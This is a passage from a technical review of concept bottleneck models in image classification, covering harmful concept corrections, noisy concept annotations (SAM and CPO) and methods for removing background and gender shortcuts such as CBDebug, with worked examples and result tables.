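Suppose the label is a number to which a red crown adds 1 and scaly legs add 10. The concept list includes the crown but not the legs, so the model also passes on a bit that is 1 if exactly one of "predicted red crown" and "scaly legs" is true. The label predictor can compute whether the legs are scaly from this bit and the predicted crown.

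The correct label for a bird with a red crown and no scaly legs is 1. If the model misses the crown, the additional bit is 0, which in this case correctly indicates no scaly legs. The label predictor outputs 0, an error of 1. When a user corrects the crown, the bit stays at 0, but combined with a red crown it indicates scaly legs. The prediction becomes 11, an error of 10.

If the model misjudges the crown in 1% of cases, correcting it raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. The additional bit still carries about 92% of the missing information about the label, and the localisation condition holds exactly. If the legs contributed more, the harm would increase without affecting either condition.

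To see how often corrections do harm, Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 lists of 50 CUB concepts, using image-level annotations. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the label predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the label loss rose above its starting value at some point. Penalising such increases during training reduced this share to 51.4%, while label accuracy stayed at about 78%.

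These percentages overstate the problem because they include even tiny increases. The largest increase in label loss averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Some of the harm may also come from the annotations. Each "correction" inserts a single worker's judgement, which may have replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

Tests on artificial data avoid this second problem because the true concepts are known. Verghese and colleagues generated data with five listed concepts and between 2 and 15 missing ones, then tested all 120 orders in which the listed concepts could be corrected. Without either additional loss, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point. Harmful orders became more common as the label depended more on the missing concepts. With both losses, the largest harm from partial corrections fell by up to 99.7%.

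### Benchmarks beyond accuracy

The audit covers one dataset and a few models. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) applies the same tests to six kinds of CBM with human concept annotations, on CUB and two datasets of objects with annotated parts.

One test uses SUB, a benchmark of synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute of a species has been replaced by another, such as a cardinal with a blue crown. A model that recognises the cardinal and infers its concepts from the species would report a red crown. The models in *CBM-Bench* detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance. They correctly reported the old attribute as absent in 50% to 61% of cases. Alshami and colleagues consider this consistent with the models having memorised a list of concepts for each class. The synthetic pictures may also be harder for networks trained on photographs, but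 that alone would not explain a result below chance.

For photographs, they compute a heat map of the pixels that raised a concept's score and measure how much of it falls on the right body part. They avoid blurring, which can introduce artefacts. On CUB, where most of the models had concept accuracies of about 96%, the share was between 26% and 40% with one common way of computing the map and between 53% and 68% with another, and the ranking of the models also changed. The size of the body part matters too, since a map spread evenly over the picture would score 5% for a part that covers 5% of it. These results are therefore weaker evidence than those from substituting attributes.

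Alshami and colleagues also measure purity, which is high if each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. CBMs that round their concepts had higher purity than the others on all three datasets, and almost no concept-to-label leakage.

The PartImageNet dataset has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reaches about 12% label accuracy. CBMs that round their concepts reached 9% to 10%. Those that do not round them reached 71% to 75%, with concept accuracies of 98% or more, so nearly all of their label accuracy came from information that the concepts do not contain.

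On CUB, by contrast, the CBMs that round their concepts reached 72% to 73% label accuracy, about the same as an ordinary image network. Their concept accuracy of 96% suggests they learned from class-level annotations, since the audit's models reached only about 80% on image-level annotations. If so, the low leakage on CUB is not evidence that the concepts came from the right parts of the bird, because a model that recognises the species and looks up that species' concepts would get the same result.

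## Learning from noisy concept annotations without class averages

Class averaging removes annotation errors, but it also removes real differences between birds of the same species and lets a network infer the concepts from the species. Other methods keep separate concept values for each image and try to make training tolerate the errors. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun et al., 2025) measures how much damage these errors do and proposes a remedy.

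### What random errors do to a CBM

Park and colleagues treated the class-level annotations of CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) as correct. They flipped each training annotation with a fixed probability, then trained an Inception-v3 concept predictor and a linear label predictor independently.

| Annotations flipped | CUB label accuracy | CUB concept accuracy | AwA2 label accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy |
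|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

On CUB, 10% noise lowered label accuracy by 16.6 percentage points (22% of the original accuracy), and 30% noise lowered it by 51 points (69%). On AwA2, 30% noise lowered it by 9.4 points (11%).

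Because many attributes are rare, flipping 10% of the annotations can make most of an attribute's positive labels wrong. Suppose 5% of birds have a red breast. The flips remove the mark from 0.5% of all pictures and add it to 9.5%, so about two thirds of the pictures marked "red breast" don't show one.

Although the annotation errors were random, about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. Park and colleagues call these concepts susceptible. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. A bird has at most 28 of the 112 concepts, so if the network has learned to predict "absent" for almost everything, the susceptible concepts may largely be the attributes that a species has. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the label predictor were all susceptible. This helps explain how a model with 85% concept accuracy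 can have 4% label accuracy.

Park and colleagues also corrupted the species labels, alone and together with the concepts, to find out which errors matter. Noise in the concepts alone did almost as much damage as noise in both. They point out that a linear label predictor has little capacity to memorise wrong labels. In independent training, wrong labels also do not affect the concept predictor.

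How much label accuracy falls depends heavily on the training scheme. With 30% noise on CUB, label accuracy was 23.3% under independent training, 47.0% under sequential training and 59.8% under joint training. But joint training reduced concept accuracy to 67.6%, compared with 89.1% for the other two schemes, which made its explanations less accurate.

By contrast, a CBM can still predict labels fairly well when the concept errors are consistent within a species. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to annotate each CUB species with the existing list of concepts. Its annotations agreed with the class-level ones only 21.8% of the time, yet a CBM trained on them reached 68.5% label accuracy, 5.8 points below the original. Every picture of a species had the same wrong values, so the network could learn them.

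### Flatter minima and targeted corrections

The proposed remedy has one part for training and one for use. In training, Park and colleagues replace the usual optimiser with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for network weights $w$ whose loss $L$ stays low when the weights change slightly:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon).$$

Each training step works as follows:

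1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient at this worse point, and use it to update the original weights.

Park and colleagues show that, in a simplified two-layer network, this penalises large internal activations and large output weights, which limits how closely the network can fit individual wrong annotations.

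On CUB, SAM raised label accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise and from 74.3% to 79.0% without noise. Adding the noise lowered accuracy by about 24 points with the usual optimiser and 25 with SAM, so SAM improved training in general but did not make the model less sensitive to noise. On AwA2, SAM did reduce this sensitivity, as 20% noise lowered accuracy by 2.0 points instead of 4.1.

When the model is in use, a person corrects the concepts about which it is least certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probability $\hat c_j$:

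$$H(\hat c_j) = -\hat c_j \log_2 \hat c_j - (1-\hat c_j)\log_2(1-\hat c_j).$$

Ideally, the person would correct the susceptible concepts, but identifying them requires a second model trained on clean annotations. Park and colleagues use entropy as a substitute because it correlates with susceptibility within the susceptible group.

At 20% noise, correcting ten concepts per picture raised the ordinary model's label accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1% when the concepts were chosen at random, and to 82.0% when they were chosen by entropy. Combining entropy with SAM gave 85.1%, but the same combination reached only 12.4% at 40% noise. At that noise level, even correcting every concept left the ordinary model at 53.1%, because its label predictor had also learned from wrong annotations.

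The simulated corrections were class-level values, so each one also revealed information about the species. A real user looking at a single picture might enter different values.

Entropy also doesn't reveal confident mistakes. If a network has learned to predict green backs from greenish light, it may give a black cormorant in that light a "green back" score of 0.95. The entropy of that score is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for a score of 0.5, so the user would probably correct other concepts first.

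### Concept preference optimisation

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss function instead. Its method, concept preference optimisation (CPO), adapts a technique for training language models on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one.

CPO needs no new human judgements. For each picture $x$, it compares the annotation $c$ with a value $c'$ drawn at random from the concept predictor's own output. If the network gives "red breast" a probability of 0.7, then $c'$ is 1 in 70% of draws. The method assumes that the annotation is preferable to the network's draw, which is weaker than assuming that it is correct. With $\pi(c \mid x)$ for the probability that the network gives to a value, the basic version of the loss is

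$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -E\big[\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(c \mid x) - \log \pi(c' \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Take a single yes-or-no concept, and let $p$ be the probability of the annotated value. If the draw matches the annotation, the two logarithms cancel. The loss is then a constant and the network learns nothing from the pair. If the draw differs, its probability is $1-p$ and the loss becomes $-\log p$, which is ordinary cross-entropy. CPO is therefore cross-entropy applied only when the draw and the annotation disagree, which happens with probability $1-p$. The average pull of an annotation on the concept's logit is

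$$\text{cross-entropy: } 1-p, \qquad \text{CPO: } (1-p)^2.$$

| Probability of the annotated value | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A wrong annotation thus never produces a larger gradient under CPO than under cross-entropy. Penaloza and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the whole gradient and argue that this makes CPO more robust to noise.

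However, correct annotations also pull less on the network under CPO. Suppose a partly trained network gives the annotated value a probability of 0.9 when the annotation is correct and 0.1 when it is wrong. A wrong annotation then pulls 9 times as hard as a correct one under cross-entropy, but 81 times as hard under CPO, so the smaller pull alone cannot explain why CPO would help.

The formula also determines where training ends up with unlimited data. If annotators mark the attribute as present in a share $q$ of similar-looking pictures, cross-entropy leads to a score of $q$. Under CPO, the pulls in the two directions balance at

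$$s = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{\sqrt{q} + \sqrt{1-q}}.$$

For $q = 0.9$, the CPO score is 0.75, which is less confident but on the same side of 0.5, so an ideal network would predict the same concepts under either loss. Any improvement in the predicted concepts must come from how real networks learn from limited data, or from the interaction with the label loss.

Penaloza and colleagues mostly used joint training, with correct species labels throughout. They measured concept quality by AUC, the probability that a picture with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. These are their results for a standard CBM on CUB:

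| Noise added to the concepts | Label accuracy, cross-entropy | Label accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Based on annotator certainty | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| 10%, within groups such as wing colour | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 40%, within groups such as wing colour | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

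They also flipped annotations at random, at rates from 10% to 40%, on CUB, AwA2 and a collection of celebrity photographs. CBMs trained with CPO lost the least label accuracy of the models compared, and their concept AUC was usually one of the two best.

CPO preserves label accuracy much better than concept accuracy when concept annotations are noisy. With 40% noise within groups, label accuracy fell by only 2 points, but concept AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.695. The correct species labels probably kept the classifier accurate even as the concept scores became much less reliable. CPO's interaction with the label loss may also explain part of its advantage without added noise. CPO gained 4.7 points of label accuracy under joint training but only 1.1 under sequential training, where the label loss does not affect the concepts.

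To simulate noise based on certainty, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10% of the annotations that workers had rated "definitely" and up to 40% of those they had rated "not visible". This is more realistic than uniform noise, but it doesn't reproduce the error in the cormorant annotation. That annotator was certain of the green back, so the test would have given the annotation the lowest error rate. Saralajew and colleagues also found that certainty is a weak guide to CUB's errors. When they removed the unsure judgements, most of the disagreement with the class-level values remained.

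### A wrong annotation and an unusual bird

Neither team compared its method with class averaging, which would have done very well on their data. With 25 training pictures per species and 30% random flips, a majority vote within the species restores the correct value about 98% of the time. In these experiments, the correct concepts never vary within a class. CUB and AwA2 use class-level annotations, and the celebrity classes are combinations of eight face attributes, six of which serve as the concepts. The experiments can't show the main advantage of keeping a separate value for each image, because there is no variation within a class to preserve.

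In a hypothetical species, a tenth of the birds have red breasts and the rest have brown ones, and annotators make random mistakes in 2% of pictures. One picture shows a brown-breasted bird wrongly annotated "red breast", and another shows a red-breasted bird correctly given the same annotation. Class averaging gives both pictures a value of 0.12, which nearly corrects the first annotation but discards the correct information in the second.

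A third picture, of a black bird from another species, introduces confounding. Greenish light affects 3% of the pictures of every species, and annotators mark "green back" in 90% of the pictures where this light falls on a black bird. The table gives the scores that ideal networks would produce with unlimited data.

| Method | Brown bird marked red by accident | Red bird marked correctly | Black bird marked green because of the light |
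|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Class averaging | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy, with or without SAM | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| CPO | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Methods that keep one value per image handle accidental mistakes and unusual birds correctly, because each image's score depends on how annotators marked similar images. For the same reason, they fail when most annotators make the same mistake in the same light. Class averaging corrects that mistake if the light is equally common for all species. A person asked to correct uncertain concepts would probably miss it, because the network is confident about it.

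With limited data, the red bird's annotation is more likely to be mistaken for an accidental error than the table suggests, because few other birds in the collection may have red breasts. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that methods for selecting clean examples can do considerably worse when errors depend on the input, because these methods confuse correct and wrong labels.

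CPO could in principle combine individual annotations with class averages. Its full loss includes a prior distribution over concept values, which Penaloza and colleagues suggest could depend on the label. With class averages as the prior, an annotation that is unusual for its species would still influence training, but less. They did not test this version.

### Errors that remain invisible

Learning can tolerate random mistakes as long as most annotations of similar pictures are correct. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) also gives conditions under which errors that depend on the input still leave examples in the right order, from least to most likely to be positive. Green light can violate such conditions by giving a black bird a higher score for green than a greenish bird gets in normal light.

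No method can detect an error that makes the data look exactly as they would if the annotations were correct. If water makes annotators see a blue sheen on every duck, the data could be the same as if ducks really had the sheen. SAM and CPO preserve this error, just as class averages do, because similar pictures all have it. The same is true if all annotators call rufous feathers red. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove more generally that learning from noisy examples is impossible without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

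Recording uncertainty more precisely helps only when annotators are unsure. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) introduced CUB-S, a version of CUB in which annotators rate concepts from 0 to 100 instead of choosing yes or no. But an annotator misled by reflections into thinking a bird's back is green would still enter a number near 100.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines expert annotations for a few images with a vision-language model, which represents every image as a list of numbers. For each concept, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values from nearby examples, extends the experts' annotations to images with similar representations. It also estimates the uncertainty of each value, which helps to decide which concepts the experts should annotate next. With expert annotations for as little as 1% of the data,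 the concepts were more accurate than those of CBMs that relied on the vision-language model alone. The experts would still need to annotate some birds in green light, because otherwise the method has no trusted example of the light's effect.

Omitting a doubtful annotation may also be better than keeping it. In *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026), hiding 90% of the concept annotations in a small medical dataset left label accuracy essentially unchanged and lowered concept accuracy by only 1.8 points, whereas wrong annotations did more harm overall. If experts find specific errors after training, *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers a way to estimate, without retraining from scratch, how correcting them would change the model.

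## Removing shortcuts that go with the label

Averaging by label cannot remove the influence of context that correlates with the label, such as the water behind ducks. Removing it requires something beyond the labels, for example pictures of ducks on land or a person who recognises the water as irrelevant.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

Koh and colleagues used TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background identifies the species during training, to test how well ordinary CBMs resist such shortcuts. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of a place, with a different category of place for each species, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test pictures they shuffled the categories, so the robins might now stand on grassy plains.

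| Model | Label error on CUB | Label error on TravelingBirds | Concept error on CUB | Concept error on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.627 | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.496 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.482 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

The CBMs misidentified about half of the birds, compared with 63% for the standard network. Koh and colleagues say the CBMs did better because several species share each concept. In training, the sky appears behind robins and no other species, so its correlation with the label "robin" is 1. If 40 of the 200 species have black wings, "black wing" occurs with 40 kinds of background, and its correlation with any one of them is only about 0.14. A network can then predict the concept more easily from the wing than by memorising 40 backgrounds.

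With majority-vote annotations, each background goes with one fixed list of 112 values. The model could still memorise these pairings, which may explain part of the remaining error. Class averages would also allow this.

The number of wrong concepts per picture rose from about 4 to about 8, which can be enough to confuse similar species. Some of this increase may come from the cutting and pasting, because the CUB figures are for unaltered photographs.

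Sharing concepts helps less when the species that share a concept also share a background. TravelingBirds assigns background places to species at random, so black-winged species have unrelated backgrounds. In real photographs, most species with a duck-like shape appear on water, so the concept "duck-like shape" is correlated with water much as the label is.

### Marking the shortcut and retraining

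In CBDebug, which Enouen and Galhotra presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, a person points out the shortcuts. The method works with CBMs that find their concepts without human annotations, because these often have separate concepts for the background. Two such models are PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, which uses CLIP to score concepts described in words. For Waterbirds, the pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water and land, Post-hoc CBM's concept list combined the CUB attributes with objects and scenery such as "bamboo" and "harbor".

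The procedure has five steps:

1. A person looks through the concepts and marks those that should not affect the label. CBDebug deletes them from the model.
2. The original concept predictor scores every training picture on the marked concepts. These scores serve as a record of the background, which nobody annotated.
3. Permutation weighting gives each picture a weight, so that the marked concepts no longer go with the label in the weighted data.
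4. Augmentation adds marked concepts to pictures that fit the shortcut.
5. The model trains again on the weighted and augmented pictures.

Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, developed the third step for medical and economic studies in which nobody assigned the treatments at random. In CBDebug, the label $y$ takes the place of the treatment, and the scores $v$ on the marked concepts take the place of the patients' characteristics. Shuffling the labels in a copy of the dataset breaks any link between $y$ and $v$. A classifier then learns to estimate the probability $\eta(y,v)$ that a given pair comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of picture $i$ is the corresponding odds:

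$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}.$$

Pairs occur with probability $p(y)\,p(v)$ in the shuffled copy and $p(y,v)$ in the original. If both datasets are the same size, a perfect classifier outputs

$$\eta(y,v) = \frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y)\,p(v)+p(y,v)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y,v)}.$$

A picture's weight is the number of pictures with its label and background that we would expect if the two were independent, divided by the actual number. Of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If label and background were independent, $1{,}113 \times 3{,}554 / 4{,}795 \approx 825$ pictures would show a waterbird on land. Only 56 do, so each should get a weight of $825/56 \approx 14.7$.

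| Group | Training pictures | Expected if independent | Exact weight | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last column gives CBDebug's average weights for one randomly selected user. They are less extreme than the exact weights, probably because the concept scores are imperfect indicators of the background. In the original data, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds are on land. With the exact weights, both shares would be 74%. With CBDebug's average weights, they are about 88% and 39%, so the weighting removes nearly half of the difference between them.

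A single shuffle can leave some correlation by chance, so Enouen and Galhotra average the weights over five shuffles. They also compute each picture's weight with a classifier that was not trained on that picture.

A few pictures with very large weights can make training unstable, which is the reason for the augmentation step. The probability of altering picture $i$ is

$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u_i}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

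with $\gamma = 2$ in most of the experiments. If every picture had its group's average weight, CBDebug would alter all waterbirds on water, 85% of landbirds on land, 42% of landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends the picture with a generated image of a marked concept, in a ratio of three to one. A duck on a lake might get a faint layer of bamboo. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that show a marked concept. The label stays the same in both cases.

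### How well CBDebug works

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for each model. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where the model does worst) and the standard deviation between runs.

| Version of the model | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 25.8% ± 3.0 |
| Marked concepts deleted | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 13.9% ± 15.8 |
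| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 33.2% ± 6.4 |
| Weighting without augmentation | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 55.6% ± 15.2 |
| Augmentation without weighting | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 25.9% ± 11.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 51.9% ± 16.2 |

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for PIP-Net and by 26.1 points for Post-hoc CBM. But Post-hoc CBM was still right only about half the time on its worst group, which is about what guessing between the two labels would achieve. Before CBDebug, it did worse than guessing on that group because the background systematically led it to the wrong label.

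Deleting the marked concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly and made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because Post-hoc CBM uses only 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net uses 100 to 200. A model that relies mainly on "lake" and "forest" has little left to base its predictions on when both are deleted. When the language model GPT-3.5, rather than the students, marked the concepts, deletion alone reduced the worst-group accuracy of Post-hoc CBM to 2.5%.

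The results for Post-hoc CBM vary a lot. A standard deviation of 16.2 over six sessions gives a standard error of about 6.6 points, so it is fairly certain that the model improved, but not by how much. The data can't show whether augmentation helps this model, since weighting alone did slightly better. Part of the variation may come from the users, who agreed on 97.9% of the PIP-Net concepts but only 51.4% of the Post-hoc CBM concepts. Using GPT-3.5's choices, CBDebug reached 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.0.

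GPT-3.5 also marked concepts for photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blonde or dark hair, and gender was the shortcut. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

These gains are in label accuracy. For Post-hoc CBM, CBDebug retrains only the final linear layer, so the scores of the remaining concepts do not change. If water in the picture raised the "duck-like body" score before, it still does. For PIP-Net, CBDebug retrains the whole network, which could make the concepts less dependent on the background.

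### Gender cues in pictures of actions

Tong and colleagues studied a shortcut that is harder to pinpoint. The training pictures for their action-recognition CBM show mostly men doing some actions and mostly women doing others. The data contain 20,792 pictures, almost equally divided between men and women, but the more common gender in each action accounts for 61.5% of its pictures on average. A model could therefore recognise an action partly from the person's gender.

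Their measure of bias comes from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) and has three parts. Dataset leakage is how accurately one can guess the gender from the true action label. Model leakage is how accurately one can guess it from the model's predicted label. Bias amplification is model leakage minus dataset leakage, after adding random errors to the true labels to make them as inaccurate as the predictions.

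Suppose there are only two actions, repairing and cooking, with 100 pictures each. Men make up 70% of the people repairing and 30% of those cooking. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, guessing "man" when the label is "repairing" and "woman" when it is "cooking" is right in 66% of cases. Now suppose a model also mislabels 10% of each class, but its errors are all on women who are repairing and men who are cooking. Of the 100 pictures it labels "repairing", 80 show men, so the same guess is right in 80% of cases. The model is as accurate as the random labels, but its bias amplification is 14 points, the difference between 80% and 66%.

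Balancing the data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, sampling the pictures to make the numbers of men and women more equal reduced dataset leakage faster than model leakage, so bias amplification hardly changed.

Tong and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, a top-k filter, keeps only the $k$ highest concept scores for each picture and sets the others to zero. This limits how much information about gender the many small scores together carry. With $k=30$, the model reached 37.5% accuracy, about three times what they got by making the label predictor sparse enough to use a similar number of concepts. It approached the accuracy of a network without a bottleneck only at $k=1000$, which is too many concepts for a readable explanation.

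The second remedy removes concepts associated with gender. To find them, Tong and colleagues trained the CBM to predict gender and looked for the concepts with the largest weights. These included obvious cues such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". They also used a language model to rate the concepts for bias, and removed the 46 rated most biased.

Adversarial training, the third remedy, adds a second network that tries to guess the person's gender from the CBM's output. Let $s_i$ be the recorded gender, $a$ the second network and $L_A$ its error. The usual form of such training is

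$$\min_f \max_a \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(\hat c_i), y_i\big) - \beta\, L_A\big(a(f(\hat c_i)), s_i\big)\Big].$$

The second network minimises its own error, while the label predictor $f$ is trained to predict the action correctly and to make that error large. The constant $\beta$ balances these two objectives.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a bottleneck | 44.10% | 8.68% |
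| The same with adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| CBM with a sparse label predictor | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| The same with adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| CBM with a top-k filter | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same with adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

Tong and colleagues report that their best model, in the last row of the table, has 28% less bias amplification than the model in the first row, but is 1.4 points less accurate. Much of the reduction in bias amplification comes from adversarial training, which also works without concepts. The best CBM has 13% less bias amplification than the adversarially trained network without a bottleneck, and almost the same accuracy.

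The CBM makes it possible to see what adversarial training changed. For "frying", the contributions of concepts closely tied to frying rose most, while the contribution of "a kitchen timer", which also fits cooking in general, fell. However, some of the large weight changes involved concepts unrelated to frying, which suggests that these concepts had carried other information.

### How a deleted shortcut returns

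Removing the gendered concepts and retraining the label predictor did not lower bias amplification. Tong and colleagues suspect that the new predictor found the same information in the remaining concepts. They then kept the original predictor and set the removed concepts to zero only when using the model. This lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points for the concepts chosen by their gender weights and by 0.3 points for those chosen by the language model, while accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

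Enouen and Galhotra could see by name which concepts replaced the deleted ones. The original Post-hoc CBM used "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds, and "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds. After users deleted such concepts, ordinary retraining put "water" and "bamboo" among the five most important concepts. After CBDebug, the top five were all bird attributes, but for waterbirds they included "orange wings" and "orange nape", which few waterbirds have.

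Concepts can replace each other because their scores overlap. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) searched a bank of 224 concepts for shortcuts in an ordinary network. For landbirds, the three strongest were "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot". When they removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank, they found "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead. This overlap helped their method, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points without the two best concepts. But it also means that deleting one concept is not enough to remove a shortcut.

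The form of the label predictor also matters. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant concepts, with scores computed from the real concepts and noise. On Waterbirds, a sparse linear label predictor selected about five concepts per class, and 78% of them were these irrelevant ones. Their label predictor, which fits a curve for each concept instead of a single weight, selected none. They prove that, in the ideal case, it ignores any concept that adds no information about the label. This helps against redundant substitutes, but it would not remove "lake" itself, because a lake does help to predict the label in the training pictures.

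### Concept sets that leave out the shortcut

Leaving background concepts off the list also fails if the scores of the other concepts depend on the background. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) built a Post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds with only the 112 bird attributes from CUB. A classifier given only this model's concept scores still correctly identified the background as land or water in 72.8% of pictures. With a CBM trained on human annotations of the same attributes, the figure was 53.0%, close to chance.

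They suggest two explanations. CLIP may have learned from its training images to associate waterbirds' attributes with the sea. Its continuous scores may also leak more information than yes-or-no annotations do.

Their own method first builds a concept list without shortcuts and then annotates it automatically:

1. GPT-3 lists visual features that distinguish the classes.
2. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, describes each training picture in a sentence. GPT-3 extracts keywords from the descriptions, and a program computes how strongly each keyword correlates with the label.
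3. The program removes concepts that resemble a strongly correlated keyword.
4. LLaVA answers yes or no for each remaining concept in each picture, and a CBM trains on the answers.

If the descriptions mentioned water in exactly the Waterbirds pictures with a water background, the correlation with the label would be 0.87, far above the threshold of 0.3. For a set of cat and dog pictures, the procedure removed "leash", "a cat bed" and "a cat toy". But a correlation doesn't show whether a feature belongs to the animal, so the procedure would also remove "webbed feet" if the descriptions mentioned them often.

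Kim and colleagues also compared three sources of values for the same 112 attributes on Waterbirds:

| Source of the concept values | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP scores | 31.6% | 91.7% |
| LLaVA's answers | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| Human annotations | 85.0% | 98.4% |

All three rows use the same concept list, so the differences must come from how the models obtain the concept values. With a list from the paper's own procedure, the LLaVA-based model reached 83.2% on the worst group and 94.2% on average. An ordinary network reached 72.6% on the worst group.

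The human annotations here are majority votes, so the last row is also the closest available test of how well class averages would work when ducks appear in front of water. The CBM did better than the ordinary network, perhaps because water indicates only that the bird is probably a waterbird, which does not determine most of the 112 values. The 13-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy suggests that the background still has some influence.

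LLaVA's answers described the birds poorly. It answered "yes" for 92% of the attributes that the human annotations mark as present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers matched the annotations. A model trained on these answers can avoid relying on the background and still give wrong explanations.

Backgrounds misled LLaVA much as reflections misled the annotator of the cormorant. It often labeled a can opener as wooden when the opener lay on a wooden table. After other vision models removed the background, the share of can openers it labeled as wooden fell from 21% to 3%. Correcting this concept and one other raised worst-group accuracy on can openers and letter openers from 80% to 90%.

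### What each method requires

The methods differ mainly in who or what identifies the shortcut. *Discover and Cure* identifies it automatically. It divides the pictures of each class into clusters and measures how much a concept's influence on the label varies between clusters. For example, "bed" might help to recognise cats in indoor pictures but not in outdoor ones, while the shape of a cat helps in both. The method treats the most variable concepts as shortcuts and blends images of them into pictures of the other classes.

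On Waterbirds, this raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.7%. But Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which requires knowing which pictures belong to them. The criterion could misclassify a real difference as a shortcut. For example, if the clusters separated red males from brown females, "red breast" would look unstable.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) suppresses shortcuts without needing labels for the bias or the groups. It breaks a trained network's internal activations into separate directions and uses gradients to find those that represent shortcuts. Suppressing these directions substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs.

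Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It reached about 91% accuracy on the worst group, more than any of the CBMs, but someone has to label the background of every training picture.

| Method | Information required about the shortcut |
|---|---|
| CBDebug | Separate concepts that represent it, and someone to mark them |
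| Top-k filter | None |
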